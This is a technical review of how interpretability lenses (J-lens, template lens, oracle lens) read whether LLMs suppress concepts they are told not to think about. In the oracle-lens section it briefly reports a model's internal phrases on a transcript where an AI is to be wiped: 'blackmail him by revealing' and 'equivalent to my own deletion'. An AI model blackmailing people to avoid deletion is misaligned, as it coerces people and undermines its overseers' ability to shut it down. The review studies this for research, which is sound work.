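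*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about open models. It found that on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", some attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", while others attend more to "the capital of", which promotes cities in general. Some neurons then promote a stock alternative, such as "Paris". The model avoids "Madrid" by failing to retrieve it, rather than retrieving it and ruling it out. This would explain why models fail more often when they are more confident, since a well-known answer is harder to suppress. If models retrieved the answer in order to exclude it, knowing it better should help.

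The difference may come from where the instruction appears in each prompt. In the France experiment, the model reads the whole description before it learns that it must avoid the country, so it has probably already inferred France. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the word "not" comes before "Spain", so the model can weaken the retrieval of Madrid from the start. If this is right, putting the instruction before the description should make the early representation of France less important. The models also differ. The France experiment used Claude, and the negation study traced the mechanism only in open models, so researchers would need to run both kinds of prompt on the same model.

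An ordinary ban such as "Do not mention knives" has features of both. It names the concept, so the model can't avoid representing it at that token, but the model doesn't have to retrieve the concept again while it describes the stove. Nobody has repeated the early and late ablations on this kind of instruction.

### The attention-tagging hypothesis

None of these experiments explains how an instruction makes a concept stronger or weaker while the model copies an unrelated sentence. Lindsey offers a speculative hypothesis in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a little information about "aquariums" into every later position under any instruction. An instruction could change how much is carried by tagging parts of the prompt as more or less worth attending to.

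Attention has a natural place for such a tag. Each token offers a vector called a key, and the position doing the reading produces a vector called a query. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens with equal attention scores, so each gets 2% of the attention. If an instruction to think about aquariums adds a component to the key for "aquariums" that raises its score by 2, its weight rises to 13%. If an instruction not to think about them lowers the score by 2 instead, the weight falls to 0.3%. It can never reach zero, which would fit the faint traces of the concept that often remain under "don't think" instructions.

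Lindsey suspects that the mechanism developed to help models talk about a topic when asked, and that "think about" instructions also use it. The same tag would explain why promises of reward and threats of punishment have nearly the same effect as direct instructions, because all three could set it.

Those same prompts, however, rule out the simplest version of the idea, that the tag sits on the concept's own word. In the threat, "aquariums" comes before "punished". A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so nothing at the position of "aquariums" can reflect the punishment, yet the threat still weakens the concept. The instruction that citrus fruits are irrelevant to the task also puts the concept first. The tag would have to sit on a later token, such as "punished" or the full stop, that has already gathered information about aquariums. Lindsey allows for this by describing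 the tagging of either a token or a sentence.

The instruction could also act through the query and leave the keys in the prompt unchanged. The negation study provides some evidence for this. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" to a question shifts the vector at the last token of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases and moved the output of later attention layers back towards what it had been for the question without "not". The keys at all the earlier tokens stayed the same, so at least part of the change in attention must have come from the query. The study also found that changes in attention weights mattered more than changes in the information at the attended tokens. This supports the general idea of turning attention up or down, but not the specific idea of a tag on the key. The study also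 tested negated questions rather than instructions not to think about something.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that average attention to the name was lower under the ban than under the request, which is compatible with a tag but also with many other explanations. Some heads attended more to the name under the ban, so a defender of the hypothesis would have to say that the tag attracts some heads and repels others. That hypothesis predicts very little until someone specifies which heads respond to the tag.

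Confirming the hypothesis would take several experiments on the copying task. Researchers would compare the keys in matched "think" and "don't think" prompts, looking for a difference that is similar for aquariums, bread and volcanoes. They would then transfer that difference from one prompt to the other without changing the queries or the information that attention carries. If the tag is real, adding the "don't think" component to a "think" prompt should weaken the concept at the copied tokens, and the reverse swap should strengthen it. A component found with direct instructions should also have these effects when the prompts use rewards and punishments, and on concepts left out of the search. Swapping the queries instead would test the main alternative.

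Gurnee and colleagues identified 1% of the attention heads in the workspace layers as unusually good at carrying J-space content from one token to another. These may be the heads to examine first. When researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time, which fell to 9% when these heads were disabled. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate. Disabling the identified heads changed the model's next-word prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. If they also carry "aquariums" from the instruction to the copied sentence, disabling them should remove most of the gap between "think" and "don't think" without disrupting the copying.

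Any such test would need to include a prompt that only mentions the concept. In the J-lens results, "don't think" left the concept about as active as a mention did, while calling it irrelevant made it less active. A tagging account can explain this difference if only the second instruction lowers the tag, but the account did not predict it. Measuring the tag under all three prompts would show whether "don't think" fails because it never lowers the tag or because the concept reaches the copied tokens by another route.

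## What readings from early and late layers can show

If a readout gives *knife* the same score at three depths of a network while the model writes "stove", the score means something different at each depth. In the first few layers, the residual stream holds little information beyond the current token, so the score may reflect only that stoves and knives both belong in kitchens. In the middle layers, it suggests that the concept is active although the model isn't writing about it. In the last layer, it means "knife" is a likely next word.

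The scale of the scores also changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and a concept has a different direction at each layer, so unrelated concepts can score higher by chance at some layers than at others. For example, a cosine of 0.08 might be unusually high at layer 20 but ordinary at layer 50.

### Three bands of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 into early layers (roughly the first third), workspace layers (from about 38% to 92% of the way through) and output layers (the last few). To find the bands, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions at every pair of layers. Two layers count as similar if the same words lie close together in both, for instance if "knife" is close to "blade" and far from "orange". The layers fell into three blocks, and four other measures change at about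 the same depths:

| Measure | Early layers | Workspace layers | Output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steeply more often |
| Peakedness of the J-lens scores | Near zero | High | Falling |
| Persistence of the top word across nearby tokens | Near chance | High | Falling towards chance |
| Share of the available dimensions that the J-lens directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

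Peakedness here is the excess kurtosis of the J-lens scores for the whole vocabulary at one position. If the scores are bell-shaped noise, peakedness is zero. If five words in a vocabulary of 10,000 score 15 standard deviations above such noise, it is about 20. Persistence is low in the early layers because the lists are noise, so nothing carries over from one token to the next. It is also low in the output layers because the list follows the text, which changes with every token.

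Placing the boundaries involves some judgement. Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, which makes the changes look sharper than they are, and in some models the changes are more gradual. They concede that they set the late boundary after looking at the statistics, without a principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from an output one. The next token also sometimes appears in the workspace layers.

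Other models have bands too, but not always the same ones. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar split between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The split was visible even when the researchers computed the J-lens from a single prompt, so it doesn't depend on the amount of data. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in that small, old model, so Claude's bands are a poor guide to very small models.

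### Noise in the early layers

In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens lists are mostly noise. The logit lens and tuned lens can't be used to check them, because the three lenses almost never agree on the top word in those layers.

The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the others at these depths, but its advantage comes entirely from its fixed offset, not from information in the activation. In the early layers, its trained matrix leaves the activation almost unchanged, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset, the output became nearly identical to that of the logit lens. The offset is the same for every input and presumably favours words that are common in any text. It shifts the scores in much the same way under both prompts, so it can't help compare a ban with a mention.

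The noise has two possible explanations. The early layers may hold no concepts that the model could put into words, because the model is still interpreting the text. Or they may hold such concepts in a form that the J-lens can't read. The lens approximates all the remaining layers with one matrix, and that approximation should be worst where the most layers remain.

An experiment with ambiguous words bears on the question. Gurnee and colleagues took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the starting vectors for the two names, the blend is $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation $h$ at that token had moved from its value for country B to its value for country A:

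$$s = \frac{(h - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B \rVert^2}.$$

This measure doesn't use a lens. In the early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so a blend with 30% of country A gave about 0.3. From about 38% of the way through the layers, $s$ stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$, so the model had settled on one country by then.

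The model's interpretation becomes fixed at about the depth where the J-lens lists become readable, which is good evidence that the lens did not create the boundary. The switch is gradual, sharpening between 21% and 42% of the way through the model. The experiment does not show that the early layers are empty. When the name was not a blend, the country appeared in the J-lens list after only a few layers, so the lens can read some early content, at least when the concept is the word at that position.

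Other work suggests that the lens itself causes some of the noise in early layers. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* starts from the concern that errors build up as the slopes are calculated backward from the last layer. The R-lens holds some terms of that calculation fixed to limit the errors. It gives clearer lists in early layers and finds concepts that the J-lens misses. But *U-Space* (2026), which uses lens directions to measure a model's uncertainty, found no improvement over the J-lens in early layers. How much of the noise comes from the lens may depend on the concept.

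*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* argues that the J-lens should miss, at every depth, any concept that a model holds in mind without it influencing the next token, because the lens is built from effects on the output. This seems too strong, because the lens averages those effects over other texts and did detect the concept of citrus fruits while Claude copied an unrelated sentence. The argument holds only for concepts stored in a form that rarely affects the output in ordinary text.

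A J-lens list from an early layer that doesn't include *knife* is therefore not evidence of suppression, because the list would probably be noise even if the prompt asked for knives. Linear probes have the opposite problem. They can score well in early layers just by recognising words. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes for social bias on two older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, the probe worked best in layer 1 or 2, where information about individual words is strongest. This is another reason to suspect that the early peaks in Ramnauth and Scassellati's probe scores reflect the concept's name in the prompt.

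### The switch to the next word

The lists from the output layers are easy to read, but they describe the next token, and all three lenses converge on it. In the citrus-fruit example, "edly" replaced "orange" in these layers, although the request for citrus fruits was in the prompt throughout.

If a concept leaves the top of the list even when the prompt asks for it, its absence under a ban is weak evidence that the ban suppressed it, because the word being written may have displaced it. The workspace layers can help separate these explanations. Suppose *knife* is active 70% of the way through the layers under both "think" and "don't think", but gone by the last layer under both. Then the next word has probably displaced it. If *knife* is active in the workspace layers under "think" but not under "don't think", displacement is a much less likely explanation.

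The output layers are the right place to check whether the model is about to write a banned word. In Rana's tests, where the question called for the word, readings from successes and failures differed only in the last several layers.

### Signals that fade before the last layer

The copying tests with concept vectors show the same difficulty. When a model is told to think about a concept while copying text, the signal for that concept falls to baseline by the final layer in Opus 4.1 and other recent Claude models, but stays above baseline in all the Claude 3 models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey calls the signal that fades "silent" and the one that lasts a "motor impulse", which implies that the older models were close to saying the word.

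In the replication on 14 open models, the signal faded most clearly in Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen models tested. Smaller Qwen models and some Gemma 3 models had a similar but smaller drop, and the Tulu 3 models had none. The pattern also varied between words. In Qwen3-14B, the signal for "mirrors" faded by the last layer, but the signal for "denim" did not.

A lasting signal had little effect on the text. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the correct sentence a high probability under both "think" and "don't think", including models in which the signal lasted to the end. This result excludes the last token of each sentence, where all the models did poorly under "think", often because they predicted a comma and more text. When Gemma 3 27B wrote the sentence itself, it sometimes included the concept, so the signal may affect what some models write when they can add words.

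Lindsey suggests that the signal fades because newer models are more confident about the next token, whose representation drowns out everything else. The cosine could fall for this reason even if the concept stayed just as strong. Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the concept lies along the first axis, which gives a cosine of 0.6. If the last layers add 40 along the second axis for the next word, the activation becomes $(3, 44)$ and the cosine falls to 0.07, but the projection is still 3. The concept would still lose influence on the output, because the model rescales the final vector before scoring the vocabulary. If the projection also fell to its baseline, the late layers would have to be removing the concept. Lindsey reports only cosines, so we can't tell whether the concept is drowned out or removed.

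The researchers who ran the replication on the 14 models tested the role of confidence. For each concept, they found the average depth at which its signal declined and the depth at which the logit lens became confident of the correct next token. They kept only the concepts whose signal had clearly declined, 17 to 39 of the 50, depending on the model. Confidence usually came before the decline, as Lindsey's explanation requires. But the signal did not reliably decline later for concepts where confidence came later. The correlation between the two depths was weakly positive and significant in only two models, and with another measure of confidence it was not significant in any.

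The test had little chance of finding a correlation. The sentences were the same for every concept, so the depth at which a model became confident varied by only 0.5 to 3.8 layers between concepts, while the depth of the decline varied by 4.5 to 16.4. Such small differences in confidence depth can't explain why one concept fades later than another, but becoming confident could still be why they all fade. A better test would check whether a concept lasts longer at tokens that are hard to predict than at easy ones.

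Whatever the cause, the last layer of these newer models is a bad place to measure the effect of telling a model not to think about a concept. The signal there is at baseline even when the model is told to think about the concept, so a "don't think" instruction would appear to suppress it completely.

### Choosing the best layer after the fact

Researchers often read many layers and report the one with the largest effect. The largest of many noisy readings will look like an effect even if the instruction did nothing.

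The Suppress score in the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues shows how much this could matter. Suppose "don't think" changed nothing, and the 50 sentences gave independent readings under each prompt. Each concept's $d'$ would then have a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$, and the average over ten independent concepts would have one of 0.063. The highest of 30 independent layers lies on average about 2.04 standard errors above zero, which gives a score of

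$$2.04 \times 0.063 \approx 0.13.$$

The median Suppress score was 0.21. The real bias could be smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar contents and both prompts use the same sentences, or larger, if the readings for different concepts rise and fall together. Either way, scores this small are weak evidence that a ban pushed any concept below its no-mention level.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure the effect on another. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) did this and found that reporting the best layer without such a split would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) estimated the bias from skipping this step at no more than 0.010. The bias was much larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied networks trained on brain recordings. Choosing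 the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the last one only because of this choice. Where there is no separate data, researchers can at least treat the best layer's score as an upper bound, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does with some of its results.

Choosing the best layer also complicates comparisons between models, because a deeper model has more layers to choose from. If the layers showed only independent noise, the best of 20 would be about 1.9 standard errors above zero on average, and the best of 80 about 2.4. The replicators avoided this problem by searching the same 19 relative depths in each of the 14 models.

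But layers at the same relative depth may not do the same thing in different models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) places the workspace at layers 6–44 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 8–59 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Both ranges start about 13% of the way through, compared with 38% in Sonnet 4.5. If the criteria are comparable, a layer a quarter of the way through is in the workspace in these two models but in the noisy layers before it in Sonnet. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averaged over a range of layers fixed beforehand, so that its results would not influence the choice. But it took that range from Claude's 38–92%, which may not suit another model.

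### What a sound report would contain

A sound report on a ban would show the readings at every layer under every prompt. Readers could then see whether the ban lowers the concept's readings throughout the workspace layers or only in the late layers, where the next word dominates. If the report also summarizes the readings in a single number, the researchers should have chosen which layers to include beforehand or by using other concepts.

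Each layer also needs its own baselines from a prompt that never names the concept, a prompt that only mentions it, and unrelated concepts scored on the same tokens. For a probe, it is also useful to test an untrained copy of the network. In the study of brain recordings, the largest middle-layer advantage that remained after a fair choice of layer also appeared in a network with random weights, so it came from the network's design, not its training.

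The report would also need a causal test at the depth in question. In the France experiment, removing the concept from the early workspace layers made avoidance worse, while removing it from the late ones made avoidance better. A score for "France" at either depth could not have shown this difference.

Among the studies of bans, Rana's comes closest to this standard. It includes readings at every layer and a causal test, but no prompt that merely mentions the word.

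## What a vocabulary of single tokens can show

Even at the right layer, a lens can list only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. In the Claude models, "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" each take several tokens, so the J-lens has no direction for either. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a transcript involving blackmail, the top entries were the fragments "black" and "ext". On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

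In a study of bans, this can cause both false negatives and false positives. A researcher who searches the lists for "blackmail" will never find it, and may conclude that the ban worked. But if they accept "black" instead, they may count a trial in which the model was representing a colour. In the experiment where Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, the evidence for the concept was "bridge" in the finished model and "Golden" in its base model. The models were copying a sentence about an old painting, which might evoke "golden" without any bridge. Thirty of the 40 concepts in that experiment were famous names, so many of its hits presumably depend on fragments like these.

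Scoring only a word's first token has the same weakness. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in five open models, so each word had a J-lens direction to serve as the right answer. The researchers split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", and checked which of the 500 directions was closest to the first fragment's direction. This matched the original word in only 29–58% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the two fragments' directions matched it in 23–67%. An average also ignores word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

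The vocabulary also differs between models. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, when the text was ambiguous, such as a line of verse without context, the J-lens listed single Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean?" A model whose vocabulary has no such token could be in the same state without the J-lens showing it.

### Overlapping words and split scores

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000 word directions at each layer. If the residual stream has 5,000 dimensions, at most 5,000 of them can be at right angles to one another, so the rest must overlap with some of these. Random directions would overlap very little, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.014$. But related words tend to have similar directions because they have similar effects on what the model writes. An activation about sandwiches may therefore raise the scores for "bread", "loaf" and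 "toast" together. If bread is the banned concept, copying a sentence about lunch could produce a hit.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a remedy, decomposition, that removes near-duplicates from the list. But decomposition may keep "loaf" and drop "bread", which would look like suppression to a researcher who tracks only "bread".

Synonyms, spellings and translations cause a related problem because they compete with one another for rank. Suppose the J-lens gives 10% probability each to "bread", "Bread", "loaf" and the Chinese word for bread, and 15% to "sentence". The four forms of the bread concept have 40% in total, but "sentence" ranks first, so a test that requires "bread" to rank first would miss the concept.

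Researchers can reduce this problem by combining related words. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured whether Qwen3-8B represented a claim as false by counting how many of the top ten entries were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsehood, error and confusion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* instead added up the J-lens probabilities of groups of related tokens, which also captures forms that rank below the top ten. Both approaches depend on choosing the words well, and a longer list will match more often by chance.

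### How often a word appears by chance

A top-ten list always has ten entries, even if the activation contains nothing that a word could describe. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and their order is random, a given word has a probability of 10 in 150,000, or 1 in 15,000, of reaching the top ten at one layer and one token position. A search over 20 layers and 12 positions covers 240 such cells. If the cells were independent, the word would appear in at least one of them with probability

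$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{15{,}000}\right)^{240} \approx 1.6\%.$$

A search for any of 50 words would have about a 1 in 300 chance of a match in each cell and would find at least one match by chance in 55% of trials. The study of false claims avoids this problem by averaging its count over the whole response instead of looking for a single match.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports a similar baseline for its own searches. If the rankings at every layer were shuffled, the right concept would reach the top ten at some layer in 0.14–0.33% of cases, depending on the model.

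The 1.6% assumes that cells are independent and that all words are equally likely to appear, and both assumptions are wrong. Neighbouring cells have similar contents, so chance appearances come in clusters. If each cluster filled ten cells, there would be only about 24 separate opportunities, and the probability would fall to 0.16%. A word 50 times as likely as the average one would have a 55% chance of appearing, the same as for the list of 50 words.

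The true rate for a particular word could therefore be far below or far above 1.6%, and no general formula will give it. Measuring it requires a no-mention baseline for the same word, sentence and cells. The copying tests on Claude had such a baseline, and it was near zero.

### Common words and the GPT-2 replication

The failed attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 shows how much word frequency can distort a ranking. Over 60 prompts, it recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. In GPT-2 Small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two. The logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd in every layer.

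Both lenses finish with the model's final step, which in GPT-2 adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation contains. The amount differs between tokens. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, it correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. When the replicator subtracted this amount, the median rank at the first layer fell from 43rd to 910th for the logit lens and from 2,759th to 40,992nd for the J-lens. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

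One variant of the J-lens seemed to reverse the result, beating the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers after the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all were filler, such as commas and spaces. Filler is so common that a list of filler tokens can predict the next token fairly well while ignoring the activation. The remaining matrix entries mostly involved two of the few dimensions in which GPT-2 has extremely large values.

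When a researcher studying bans compares one word's score under two prompts, before conversion to a probability, the fixed amount cancels out. It doesn't cancel out between different words, so "bread" could reach the top ten with less support from the activation than "aquariums" would need. A higher hit rate for "bread" might then reflect only its frequency. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* don't have this bias because they rescale the final vector without adding anything to it. Common words could still have an advantage in these models if their unembedding directions are longer.

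The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against the J-lens itself, mainly because it comes from a test of next-token prediction. The J-lens was not built for that and did it poorly on Claude too. The small fitting sample probably doesn't explain the result, since increasing it from 30 passages to 150 changed little, and ten passages were enough on Sonnet 4.5.

A second GPT-2 test, which is harder to dismiss, scored both lenses on the next five tokens, where the J-lens might be expected to do better because it averages over effects on later text. The J-lens assigned those tokens a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 Medium, which is nearly three times as large, the J-lens's disadvantage was smaller but grew for tokens further ahead. However, the next five tokens of ordinary text seldom name a hidden concept, and the replication did not test whether either lens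 could find one.

Small models can give a different result when the test uses hidden concepts. In the tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six prompt sets in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is still more than twice the size of GPT-2 Medium. The GPT-2 result is therefore a good reason not to use the J-lens to predict text in very small models, but it doesn't show whether the lens can find a forbidden concept in them.

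### A direction for each whole word

The J-lens can't easily be extended to "blackmail", because the model has no score for the word's second token until it has written the first. Gurnee and colleagues propose the template lens, which builds a direction for a whole word from examples instead of slopes. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead naturally up to each one and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word itself. The average activation at the end of a word's passages is $\mu_w$, and the word's direction is

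$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the passages, $\Sigma$ records how activations vary across them, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Subtracting $\mu$ works as it does for a concept vector. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot in any text. For example, if a word shifts two uncorrelated dimensions by 10 and 2, and their variances are 100 and 1, the direction is $(0.1, 2)$, ignoring $\lambda$. The second dimension dominates even though the word shifted it less.

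Gurnee and colleagues justify the template lens with the same theorem by Stein that Yan and colleagues apply to the J-lens, so their justification also relies on the unrealistic assumption that activations follow a bell curve. In practice, the template lens decoded "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Replacing the template lens's Tchaikovsky direction with its Beethoven direction changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not. On 126 questions with a hidden concept of one to four tokens, the template lens did about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got much worse as the concept got longer.

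The template lens has several faults:

- In early layers it sometimes skips the intermediate concept and lists the final answer, as the tuned lens does.
- In the final layer, the word that the model wrote next was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the lens had a direction for that word.
- A small set of irrelevant words kept appearing near the top, and the researchers simply removed them.
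- Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, and researchers must choose the words in advance.

A further concern with bans is that the model in the passages is about to write the word, whereas a model obeying a ban is not. The photosynthesis example shows that the lens can find a concept the model isn't about to write, but not how reliably it would do so under a ban.

The fixed list is also restrictive in practice. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of lenses, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,731 words and phrases, among them "ice cream" and "New Zealand". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* built a list of 38,400 concepts for its own comparison, but that list contained only 25.7% of the hidden concepts in 2,400 test questions.

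That paper proposes an alternative, the Concept Lens, which needs no list. It takes high-ranking fragments from the J-lens and has the model complete them using the original prompt, so "black" might become "black hole". It then prompts the model to remember each candidate and gives it the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The method derives a vector for the candidate from the activations during that sentence and compares this vector with the activation under study. It can start from the R-lens instead.

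| Method | Top ten when the method must find the concept | Top ten when researchers supply the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 23–47% | 80–99% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 40–62% | 82–96% |
| Template lens | 20–24% | 68–81% |

The ranges cover five open models. The last column matters more for bans, because a researcher testing one already knows the forbidden concept. Supplying the concept also avoids a bias, because if the prompt banned blackmail, the model would complete "black" as "blackmail" whatever the activation contained. Given these figures, either method could help test a ban on a concept of several tokens, although the questions tested inference and contained no bans. The researchers built the template lens themselves as a comparison for their own method, so the lens's lower scores may partly reflect how they built it.

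### Phrases instead of words

The oracle lens of Gurnee and colleagues generates short phrases instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The researchers first train a model, the reconstructor, to convert any phrase into a direction like those of the template lens. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, which takes an activation as input and outputs phrases. The reward is higher when a weighted sum of the phrases' directions, with non-negative weights, matches the activation more closely. On new conversations with Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, measured after the same kind of rescaling as in the template lens.

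On the blackmail transcript, where the J-lens found "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions its phrases predict the coming text, but at punctuation and line breaks they are often comments on the situation. The phrases at the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped included "This would be equivalent to my own deletion".

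Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens invents fewer details than natural language autoencoders do, because the reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle learns, so the reconstructor can't adapt to invented content. Computing time is a larger obstacle. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates that preparing an oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000–4,000 hours on an A100 AI processor. It estimates 20–30 hours for a template lens and about six minutes for its own method on a model that already has a J-lens.

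Gurnee and colleagues applied the oracle lens to one suppression prompt, which banned thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, and published the best-fitting of five attempts. This is too little evidence to estimate how often a concept remains represented despite a ban. A phrase such as "not thinking about the bridge" would also be hard to interpret, because it could appear simply because the model retains the instruction, whether or not it is following it.

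### How the words fit together

A list of separate words doesn't show how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show that eight is the number of legs. Similarly, "Write about bread and avoid milk" and "Write about milk and avoid bread" could both produce a list with "bread", "milk" and "avoid" at the top, even if the model understood each instruction perfectly, so the list wouldn't show which one to avoid. If the model instead stored "avoid bread" along a separate direction, the vocabulary would have no single token for it, and "bread" might not appear in the list at all.
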